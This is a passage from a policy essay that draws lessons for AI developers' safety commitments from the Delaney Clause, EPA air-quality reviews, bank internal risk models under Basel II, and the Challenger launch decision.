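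FDA granted the petition in January 2025. Its order, *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), explains that the dye appears to raise a hormone that stimulates the rat's thyroid, which makes thyroid cells multiply and form growths that can develop into tumors. Rodents are much more sensitive to this than people, and human studies have not convincingly shown that the dye changes hormone levels. FDA estimated the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, compared with 35.8 for the dose that had no adverse effect on the rats' hormones. The margin is large, although the order gives it as 210-fold and these two figures imply about 143-fold.

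The order says the rat tumors are "of limited relevance to humans". In its public announcement, FDA (2025) went further and said the way the dye causes cancer in male rats "does not occur in humans". It revoked the approval anyway, "as a matter of law". Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to comply. Losing a decorative dye may not matter much, but on FDA's reading of the evidence, the ban prevents few cancers, if any.

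FDA was still applying the clause in November 2026, when it withdrew approval for certain uses of methylene chloride and two other solvents in making colorings from turmeric, annatto and paprika. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, the agency cited the clause and also said the industry had abandoned these uses, so the ban may have cost little. Perez's *3 cancer-linked chemicals lose FDA approval for use in US food coloring* lists a trade association of color manufacturers among the petitioners.

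FDA can still take a long time to decide whether a substance causes cancer. Mondaq's *FDA Targets Food Chemicals* (2026) describes a reassessment of BHA, a common preservative, that began in February 2026. A petitioner had raised animal tumors as a concern in 1990, and FDA had questioned whether they were relevant to people.

### The case for keeping the clause

The clause has defenders. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments on the Filing of Color Additive Petition to FDA* (2023) strongly endorsed the choice Congress made in 1960. A passage reproduced on SourceWatch's wiki page *Delaney Clause* argues that vague laws leave decisions to agencies that the regulated industry may later capture.

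The two cosmetic dyes offer some support for this argument. Merrill reports that, according to a congressional committee, FDA's staff and commissioner were at first unwilling to approve them on the ground that the risk was trivial. The White House budget office appears to have played a significant part in changing that decision. The Justice Department then reportedly insisted that the commissioner withdraw his statement that the dyes "induce cancer". This pressure failed in court because the text of the clause was plain. A standard that allowed FDA to weigh the size of the risk would have been much harder to enforce against the agency.

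The clause also reduces the work of reaching a decision once the animal tests are complete. To show that the dyes posed only a trivial risk, FDA had to go beyond those tests and assess how people used the dyes and what each dose might do. The D.C. Circuit noted that looking for an exception had taken more of the agency's resources than applying the ban would have.

Congress also had to vote openly for exceptions, as it did for saccharin and pesticide residues. But the products that won exceptions had the support of many users, and FDA's treatment of peanut butter shows that officials could also make exceptions quietly. The exceptions could become outdated too. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogens in animal feed, such as the cattle hormone DES, if approved tests found no residue in the meat. By 1979 the tests for DES were at least a hundred times as sensitive as in 1958, so "no residue" had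 become a much stricter requirement.

### What a named test for AI would have in common with the clause

The clause was rigid because it set no minimum size of risk, had no review date, and allowed no override without new legislation. An AI commitment tied to a named test could easily share the first two features. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 80 percent on a biology test until it has installed particular safeguards. The 80 percent threshold measures success on the test rather than the size of the risk. Researchers might later discover that models reach that score by recalling published answers and still can't help a novice in a laboratory. The developer would then be holding back models for a reason its own scientists no longer believed, as happened with Red No. 3.

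A residue that only a modern instrument can detect is very small and may be harmless. But if engineers discover a better way to draw out an AI model's abilities, a determined user may discover it too. A model that crosses the threshold when tested this way may be more dangerous than people thought, so the developer should be slower to dismiss the result.

A review date would help, and clean-air law has one. The developer could also state the premise behind its promise, which Congress did not do in the Delaney Clause. For example, it could say that the score matters because it predicts useful help in a laboratory, and that the score will stop counting if an outside evaluator shows it doesn't predict such help. Until then the test would still apply, so anyone who wanted to drop it would have to produce the evidence.

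A company's promise differs most from the clause in how it can be overridden. Only Congress could change the clause, but a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it replaced its fixed tests. That freedom keeps a company from being stuck with a bad test, but it removes the protection that defeated the pressure on FDA. If a legislature wrote the 80 percent score into a statute without a review date, the law would have all three features.

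A promise should also specify when staff must run the test. FDA had found by 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, but it did not apply the clause to the dye's use in food until petitioners forced it to. A developer that has promised to act on a test result could likewise avoid the consequences by postponing the test.

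## Air-quality standards: rules with a date for review

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national limits on six common air pollutants every five years, whereas nobody had a duty to reconsider the Delaney Clause. EPA must review each limit thoroughly and revise it if appropriate, and the old limit stays in force in the meantime. This is planned adaptation, in which a rule comes with a fixed date and procedure for reconsidering it in the light of new evidence. According to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), Congress added the five-year reviews as a last-minute detail in 1977.

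Each limit is a number. The current limit for fine particles, which are under 2.5 micrometers across, is an annual average of 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air (all the particle limits below use this unit). EPA has to set each limit low enough to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs in doing so.

### One review, step by step

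EPA begins a review by notifying an outside group of experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, and asking for new research. For ozone, the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* shows that EPA notified the committee on 18 August 2023 and a week later asked for peer-reviewed studies published since its last search in 2020.

EPA's research staff then write a long survey of the evidence, and the committee checks that it is sound and up to date. Policy staff wait until this check is done before considering whether the evidence supports a different number. McCray and colleagues see this order as an attempt to keep policy pressure from influencing how the science is read.

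The committee sends its recommendations about a year before EPA's deadline. EPA's administrator then proposes a decision, takes public comments and makes the final choice. The administrator must explain in writing any important departure from the committee's advice. Opponents can challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, where the judges defer heavily to EPA on science but check that it considered the relevant factors and gave adequate reasons.

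EPA's duty to explain its decisions can change the standards it sets. In 2006 EPA kept the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although its scientific advisory committee had recommended 13 to 14. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 because EPA had not adequately explained it, and EPA lowered the limit to 12 in its next review.

After EPA sets a new air-quality standard, states have a year to propose which areas meet it, and EPA normally has two years to make the official designations. States with areas that fail must then write plans to reduce pollution there.

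### Fine particles from 1997 to 2026

EPA first regulated particles in 1971, when it measured all airborne dust and soot together. Studies later linked the smaller particles most strongly to disease, so EPA switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometers and then, in 1997, added a separate limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter for those under 2.5 micrometers. McCray and colleagues ask whether EPA would have redefined the problem as readily without compulsory reviews. Nobody can test this, but a law that set a permanent limit for "dust" in 1971 could easily have kept everyone measuring total dust instead of the particles most strongly linked to disease.

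EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012 and kept it there in 2020. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) describes the committee's split over the 2020 decision. Some members thought the link between particles and deaths was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm where the air was already cleaner than the limit required. The administrator took the cautious reading of the studies and noted that their average particle level was 13.5, above the existing limit.

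After the change of president in 2021, EPA reconsidered the limit without waiting for the next five-year review. Its supplement to the 2019 survey covered only the most relevant new studies. This time the whole committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. In 2024 EPA chose 9, which it expected to prevent 4,500 premature deaths, according to AP (2026).

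In November 2025, under another president, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own 2024 revision, arguing that it was unlawful because EPA had ignored costs and had not done a thorough review first. EPA had earlier said it would write a replacement, which would have required a public proposal, comments and reasons. The court unanimously refused the request on 26 June 2026. It held that only the compulsory five-year review has to be thorough, since otherwise EPA could not respond promptly to new science.

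The new limit has still had little practical effect. EPA missed the 7 February 2026 deadline for deciding which areas comply, and in July a federal judge in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027. EPA said in September that it was appealing (Lotshaw 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). Twenty-five states and several business groups have also asked the Supreme Court to hear the case against the limit. *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path* (Jones 2026) still gave 6 February 2027 as the deadline on 16 November.

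### Missed deadlines and the lawsuits about them

EPA has never completed a review of the particle limits on time. The first was due by the end of 1980, and EPA finished its reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. The 1997 limit resulted from a lawsuit by the American Lung Association, which led a federal judge in Arizona to set EPA a timetable. McCray and colleagues report that several reviews of other pollutants also began only after court orders. They suggest that a review period longer than five years might be adequate, given the pace of the science.

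These lawsuits are possible because the five-year review is a duty that citizens can ask a court to enforce, but they happen only when someone wants the review. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, found that reviews of the other five pollutants were all overdue and that nobody was suing to force one. The carbon monoxide review was the most overdue, since EPA had last completed one in 2011. Environmental groups, which usually bring these cases, feared that the current EPA would use a review to reach a result they disliked. The deadline is therefore weakest when the groups that usually enforce it distrust the agency doing the review.

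### How rarely governments plan to learn

McCray and colleagues assembled 32 reported federal initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, to find out how often US agencies update old rules as knowledge improves. Five qualified as planned adaptation, which required both a commitment in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

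More than half of the 32 initiatives failed an earlier test because they hadn't really happened or had dealt with paperwork rather than the substance of rules. Six agencies had promised to review their rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had done so. Some other programs changed rules without learning anything new, while others learned something but didn't act on it. Road-safety officials, for example, produced a series of studies on the effects of past rules, but the staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

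The five that qualified were the air-quality standards, aircraft safety certification, the monitoring of drugs already on sale, and two sets of nutrition recommendations, one for people and one for farm animals. All five had both a source of new evidence and an occasion to use it. For particles, Congress paid for a ten-year research program, planned with advice from the National Academy of Sciences, to inform the coming reviews. The researchers found their cases through informal inquiries and say there may be others, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate, but it does suggest that announcing a review date is much easier than preparing for the review.

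### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless its supporters win the argument for it again, whereas a scheduled review leaves the rule in force unless its opponents win the argument for change. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, and nobody had to show that it had failed.

Sunset clauses can lead to routine renewal instead of reassessment. Congress repeatedly renewed its moratorium on the saccharin ban, for instance. In 2001 it gave the government new surveillance powers under the Patriot Act and set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it later extended the other two several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the expiry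 date forced another vote in 2015, legislators had this new information to consider, and they reconsidered the provision seriously. They let it lapse briefly, then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection.

US states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within five years. Roughly a third of these had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. Texas kept its law, and a permanent staff studies each agency before it expires. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies this way, so expiry can lead to real reassessment when someone is assigned to prepare for it. Even in Texas, legislators failed to agree in 2019 on a bill to keep the state's plumbing board, and the governor had to use emergency powers to save it.

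For a dangerous technology, the choice between a review and a sunset clause should depend on what happens if nobody acts. A sunset clause is better suited to permissions than to restrictions. If a company's permission to sell a model expires automatically, the company has to make a fresh case for safety to keep selling it, but if its promise to withhold the model expires, the company benefits from delay.

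### Why a review date can weaken a rule

A fixed review date also lets lobbyists know when to press for changes. People who expect a rule to change may not prepare to comply with it, much as the families on the flood plain built houses because they expected levees.

Suppose a factory can install filters now for $10 million, or wait and pay $12 million for a rushed job if the limit survives. If it waits and EPA withdraws the limit, it pays nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of withdrawal is above one in six. So factories may put off installing filters even when the limit will probably survive, and the more of them wait, the stronger their case that the limit is unattainable.

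One reply is to restrict what a review may consider. A factory that wants a weaker particle limit can't win by showing that filters are expensive, because EPA isn't allowed to consider cost. It has to dispute the health evidence before a scientific committee and then a court. The events of 2025 and 2026 support this reply fairly well. The government openly wanted to drop the limit but could not do so with a court motion. It would have to write a new rule and defend it on the evidence.

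But the restriction depends on the people who apply it, and the administrator appoints the scientific committee. A new administrator dismissed all its members in 2021, so the unanimous advice behind the 2024 limit came from different people than the split advice of 2020. The new studies may well explain the change, but an outsider can't rule out the new appointments as a cause. EPA dismissed the committee again in January 2025.

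The D.C. Circuit's decision could also help a government that wants weaker limits. The law firm Bracewell (2026) expects the ruling to give EPA more freedom to reopen limits early without a full review. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the states' case, warns that such freedom gives changes of political opinion too much weight. That worry seems reasonable whether opinion next moves toward stricter or weaker limits.

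Another reply is that a review should be able to tighten a rule as well as loosen it, so that a regulated company takes a risk by asking for one. If reviews could only loosen the rule, the company would have every reason to demand a review. EPA's reviews have both tightened and loosened air-pollutant standards, though the annual limit for fine particles has only fallen.

### Review dates for AI companies

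The new AI rules require reviews much more often. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, agree to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. In most cases they must also update their report on their most capable model every six months. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that the state's attorney general can enforce with fines, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

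Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months, and chose each date itself. An annual review would not have slowed these revisions. The code and SB 53 both limit how long a company can go without reviewing its framework, but neither requires it to keep any promise unchanged for a minimum period. Anthropic could still narrow its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard, as it did in May 2025, as long as it gave its reasons.

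A bigger difference from air-quality law is that an AI developer reviews a rule that binds the developer itself, while EPA reviews standards for factories it doesn't own. Unlike EPA, the developer also doesn't have to answer the advice of an independent committee.

A five-year review cycle is clearly too long for AI. It would have scheduled the first review of Anthropic's original policy for September 2028, long after the company's models had become more than chatbots. The review would also have to be quicker than that of EPA, which identified the new particle studies in 2021 and may finish deciding which areas comply in 2027. After six years, the AI models under review would no longer be in use.

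Very short cycles have drawbacks too, as Anthropic found with its three-month assessments. A narrow review of one threshold or one test, like EPA's 2022 supplement, could be both quick and careful.

The parts of a framework also go out of date at different speeds. Tests and safeguards probably need checking with each major model, while a yearly review seems about right for capability thresholds. The rule for who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't depend much on the latest model, so a company could set it for several years.

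A developer could also let itself tighten a threshold at any time but loosen one only at the yearly review, after an outside group had published its view of the evidence. A mistaken restriction would then usually last less than a year, compared with decades for some effects of the Delaney Clause. The developer also could no longer relax a threshold in the week before a launch. But a developer that can't quickly undo a restriction may hesitate to adopt one. If the evidence is uncertain, it could adopt the restriction for a trial period of, say, three months and announce the end date at the start, before it knows which launch the restriction might delay.

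## Banks that were allowed to grade their own risks

A scheduled review may achieve little if the company under review supplies the evidence. Since the mid-2000s, bank regulators have let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, whereas the EPA doesn't ask factories to decide how harmful their smoke is. Lower estimates save the bank money. Some borrowers default every year, so economists can compare the estimates with what happened.

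### The Basel II bargain

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and lenders. It absorbs losses, so regulators require a minimum. Banks usually want to hold less than regulators would like, partly because deposit insurance and government rescues protect them from some of the consequences of failure.

The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), sorted assets into a few broad classes. Nearly every company loan needed the same capital, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to a riskier company without holding more capital. Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could keep a fixed formula much like the old one or, with a supervisor's approval, use estimates from their own statistical models of borrowers. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year.

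The minimum capital for a loan of size *A* is

0.08 × *w* × *A*,

where *w* is the risk weight. Under the fixed formula, *w* is 100 percent for an unsecured loan to a company without an outside credit rating, so a $10 million loan needs $800,000 of capital. Under the model-based approach, *w* depends on the bank's estimates. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, show that for a typical large loan, *w* is about 90 percent if the bank puts the probability of default at 1.5 percent, and about 75 percent if it puts it at 0.8 percent. The capital required falls from $720,000 to $600,000. By nearly halving its estimate, the bank has reduced its capital by a sixth, although the borrower is exactly as risky as before.

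### Lower estimates for the same borrowers

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German company loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45, most of them large, chose to use models. Supervisors approved the models portfolio by portfolio, which took years. In the meantime, these banks reported default probabilities for all their company loans, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected their capital requirements.

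The banks were much too optimistic about the approved portfolios, where their estimates affected their capital. They estimated an average default probability of 1.8 percent, but 2.6 percent of the loans defaulted. In the portfolios still waiting for approval, where the estimates didn't affect capital, the same banks were slightly too pessimistic, estimating 2.6 percent when 2.2 percent defaulted.

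The two groups of portfolios might have contained different sorts of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank had approval for the portfolio and the other was still waiting. Both banks estimated the same firm's chance of default. The estimates used to calculate capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower, even after allowing for some banks being more optimistic than others in general.

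Banks save the most capital by shading an estimate for a very safe borrower, because the risk weight rises steeply at first and then levels off. The largest errors were also among the borrowers that banks rated safest:

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimates | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
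| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Part of this pattern would appear even if the banks were unbiased, because the lowest estimates will include many that are low by mistake. But if that were the only cause, the highest estimates would have been too high, and they were also slightly too low. Behn and colleagues' rough calculation is that if the formula had used actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more than they had to hold against these loans.

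The recession can't explain the whole gap either. Banks underestimated defaults in the approved portfolios in every year of the study, including the recovery.

Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates of 15 large banks that held shares of the same loans in the United States between 2010 and 2013. Across 14,870 loans, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for that loan. The most optimistic bank was on average 25 percent below the median, and the most pessimistic was 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, and this tendency was stronger for privately held borrowers, because outsiders have less information about them to use in challenging a bank.

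Much of the disagreement between banks has nothing to do with capital, though. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks often gave very different estimates for the same loans, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. Two honest banks can easily disagree about a borrower, so a low estimate is more suspicious when it comes repeatedly from the bank that most needs it.

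In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche found a similar pattern among 115 banks in 21 countries. Average risk weights fell once regulators had approved a bank's models, especially at banks with little capital. This is weaker evidence by itself, because the banks may have moved into safer assets, and regulators had deliberately set capital requirements slightly lower under the model-based approach. The German data suggest that the intended reduction was small. Loans awaiting approval had an average risk weight of 61.6 percent under the fixed formula and would have had 59 percent under the model formula, while loans in approved portfolios averaged 49 percent.

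### Could the banks have known better?

Banks usually know more about their borrowers than regulators do, but this does not explain the low estimates, because better information should have brought them closer to the actual default rate, and they were further away. The German banks' approved models were still slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, since a model can rank borrowers correctly while understating the risk of every one of them.

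The interest rates also count against this explanation. Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on loans in approved portfolios and 7.9 percent on the others, although they reported the first group as safer. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm. Somebody at the banks seems to have understood the risk, even if someone else produced the official estimates. This evidence is weaker than the default figures because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

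A winner's curse could also explain the underestimates without any dishonesty. Suppose several banks assess a firm, and the one whose model is too optimistic offers the best terms and makes the loan. Its new loans will then default more often than it expects. The timing of the errors is consistent with this. German banks underestimated defaults more on loans they made in the year after the reform than on loans from the year before. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009, according to Behn and colleagues. The banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio gained approval.

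But a bank that won customers through honest optimism should have charged them less, not more. Plosser and Santos also tested for selective lending by looking at new loans that the reporting bank led. Lead banks arrange the loan and normally have to keep a share, so they are less free to hold only the loans they are unusually optimistic about. The link between low capital and low estimates was even stronger for these loans. Some honest selection probably took place, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern.

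Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. The motive makes little difference to the safety of the banking system, since the bank has too little capital either way. It matters more for the remedy, because a fine for lying would not fix a winner's curse.

### Trading losses and the London Whale

Estimates of trading risk are easier to check than default probabilities, because markets produce a result every day. Banks report a figure called value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the figure is accurate, a bank's losses should exceed it 0.63 times a quarter on average.

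Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank's trading losses exceeded its own reported risk figure an average of 0.54 times per quarter. That average suggests that the banks reported their risk accurately, but the rate was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the reported figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter.

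Begley and colleagues used a feature of the rules to test whether weak banks simply had weak models, which the crisis exposed. A bank whose losses exceed its figure on five days in a year faces closer scrutiny and may need more capital. A bank with four such days therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many of these days in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality probably doesn't change that sharply between four days and five, although the banks that reach five may well have somewhat worse models.

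The best-known case of a convenient risk model comes from JPMorgan Chase. By January 2012, a unit that invested the bank's spare cash had built enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Other traders called the man who placed many of the trades the "London Whale". The unit's value at risk rose above its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own, so executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month, the unit adopted a new model developed by one of its own staff, which halved its reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the unit back within its limit without selling the positions, and its traders later enlarged them.

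The bank had a respectable case for the change. Staff thought the old model overstated the risk, and the bank's model reviewers had approved the new one. But the bank's own inquiry later found that employees ran the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets. It also found that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were, and it found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the unit. In May the bank returned to the old model and revised the unit's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

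The spreadsheet error may have been innocent. But if it had doubled the reported risk instead of reducing it, the traders would probably have found it within days. An organization can end up with biased estimates just by checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

### A floor under the models

In December 2017, bank regulators agreed on a rule called the output floor. A bank must base its capital on its total assets as risk-weighted by its own models, or on 72.5% of the total as risk-weighted by the standard formula, whichever is larger. Like the ceiling in the release example, the floor limits how much a bank can gain from a biased estimate without requiring anyone to prove the bias.

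If the standard weight is 100 percent, the floor is €5.80 for every €100 lent. A German bank that lent only to the borrowers it rated safest would have had to raise its capital from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that the actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan. A bank with equal amounts in all four rows of the table would already hold €6.50 per €100, so the floor would not require any more, although the actual defaults implied €9.40. The 2017 agreement partly addresses this with minimum values for individual estimates and tighter instructions for making them.

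The floor also removes much of the reward for lending safely and measuring risk well. If a bank's borrowers did default only 0.06 percent of the time, as banks reported for the safest group, €1.90 would be the right amount under the formula, and the floor could make the bank hold three times as much. Such a bank has less reason to pay for good models. It may also replace some safe borrowers with riskier ones who pay more interest, since it would need no extra capital to lend to them, which was the original complaint about Basel I. Setting the floor at 72.5 percent instead of 100 preserves some of the reward.

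Closer supervision is another option. Behn and colleagues doubt it would be enough, because banks adapt to whatever rules they face. But *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) gives some grounds for optimism. It reports that banks under the central European supervisor had to hold more capital for lending to the same firm than banks under local supervisors, who had favored larger institutions.

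Banks face the same temptation whenever a new rule depends on their own ratings. Recent accounting rules require some German banks to set aside more money for expected losses when a borrower's rating falls below a certain level. Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, found that the banks subject to these rules gave better ratings to the same borrowers.

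Nearly nine years after the agreement, the full floor is still not in force in the largest Western banking systems. The European Union began in 2025 with a floor of 50 percent, which rose to 55 percent in 2026 and should reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain scheduled its version to begin in January 2027. In the United States, a 2010 law already stops the largest banks from using models to reduce their capital below the standard requirement. American regulators proposed a new package of capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on a Columbia Law School blog.

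### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have even more freedom than the German banks, since they usually design, run and interpret their own safety tests, often without needing anyone's approval. Finding that a risk is low can let them spend less on safeguards and launch earlier, which creates the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

The bank studies suggest that bias is most likely in results just below a threshold, at companies short of money, and in judgments that nobody else can check, so outsiders should look hardest there. They also shouldn't assume that more elaborate tests are less biased. German banks that used an advanced version of the model-based approach, in which they also estimated how much they would lose after a default, tended to have lower risk weights and higher losses than banks using the simpler version.

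AI companies also have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, because powerful models attract customers and investors. A bank, by contrast, gains little by calling its borrowers unreliable. Self-serving errors about AI might therefore go in either direction, depending on whether the company is describing a model's general ability or its dangers.

Nobody can yet compare AI developers' estimates with a record like the German default figures. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent for each of ten models, when the true chance is 10 percent and the risks are independent. There is still about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the models will cause a catastrophe, and the company's estimates would then appear to have been right.

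Some of the methods used to check banks' risk estimates don't require a catastrophe. Plosser and Santos compared different banks' estimates for the same loan and found their pattern without looking at defaults. Several evaluators could likewise assess the same AI model separately, and researchers could see whether those with the most to gain from a launch kept giving the lowest estimates. In an early example, METR and Anthropic read the same evidence and disagreed over how much AI had sped up research, but one disagreement can't reveal a pattern. The comparison would also need evaluators whose income didn't depend on their estimates, and that dependence is a problem with paid auditors in other industries.

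Developers could also forecast frequent events, as banks do with daily trading losses. Before a release, a company might predict how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find in three months, or the highest score independent testers will get from the model on a dangerous task. If the results regularly exceeded its predictions, there would be reason to doubt its estimates of rarer, worse events. A good record would be weaker evidence that those estimates were right, because a company might predict jailbreaks accurately and still misjudge whether anyone could use one to build a weapon.

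An output floor for AI would require a minimum set of safeguards for any sufficiently powerful model, whatever the developer's own tests showed. It would have the same drawback as the banking version, since a developer with good evidence that its model was harmless would still have to pay for some safeguards. It would also need a simple measure of risk that outsiders could calculate. Bank regulators already had one in Basel I's standard formula. The computing power used in training is probably the nearest equivalent for AI, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

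## The Challenger launch: judgment under schedule pressure

The bank studies compared thousands of risk estimates, but nobody recorded the conversations in which bank staff settled on them. Such a record exists for the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. Engineers and managers had argued about the launch the night before, and many of them later testified about the argument to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission. Their testimony appears in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

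### The night of 27 January

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and rubber stiffens in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, feared that the rings would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

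At 8:45 p.m. the engineers explained this by telephone to NASA managers, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Thiokol's program manager, Joseph Kilminster, supported the recommendation.

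George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy recalled objecting that Thiokol wanted a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might then be unable to launch until April. The existing rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no minimum for the joints.

The NASA side also doubted that temperature explained the damage, because soot had leaked past a ring on a 75°F flight as well as on the 53°F one. Boisjoly had inspected the parts from both flights and said the leak on the colder flight was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

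Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group talked privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly showed his photographs again and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint, but both stopped when they saw they were persuading nobody. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

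Nobody told the launch director or the two senior officials above Marshall in the chain of command. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Commission estimated that the joints were at 31°F at launch.

### How the burden of proof moved

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he didn't notice the change until days later. Probably nobody planned the change. Mulloy and Hardy asked hard technical questions, as good reviewers should, but many of those questions had no known answer, and that uncertainty now counted in favor of launching.

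Two managers can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to launch. Suppose both accept that the chance of losing the shuttle is between 1 and 20 percent, and that anything above 5 percent is unacceptable. A manager who wants proof of safety will cancel the launch because the chance might be 20 percent, while one who wants proof of danger will go ahead because it might be 1 percent.

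The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out how hard it would have been to prove that the launch was dangerous. If Thiokol had presented a proof that every joint would fail in the cold, the launch would have refuted it, because five of the six joints of this type held.

The group could still have made better use of its data. It compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The Rogers Commission looked at all 24 earlier flights. The rings in these joints had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

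(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003, or about one in 300.

A change in leak testing could also have caused the damage. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which blew holes in a protective putty and let more hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after this change. Six of the 15 flights from then on had damage, according to the Commission's table, and the same calculation for those flights alone still gives a chance of about one in 90, so cold very probably mattered. But nobody could calculate from these figures how likely a joint was to fail completely at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any previous flight, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof.

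### A rule that one manager could waive

NASA already had a formal rule that could have grounded the shuttle. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded the second. Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, which Marshall defined as staying in place until somebody solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger.

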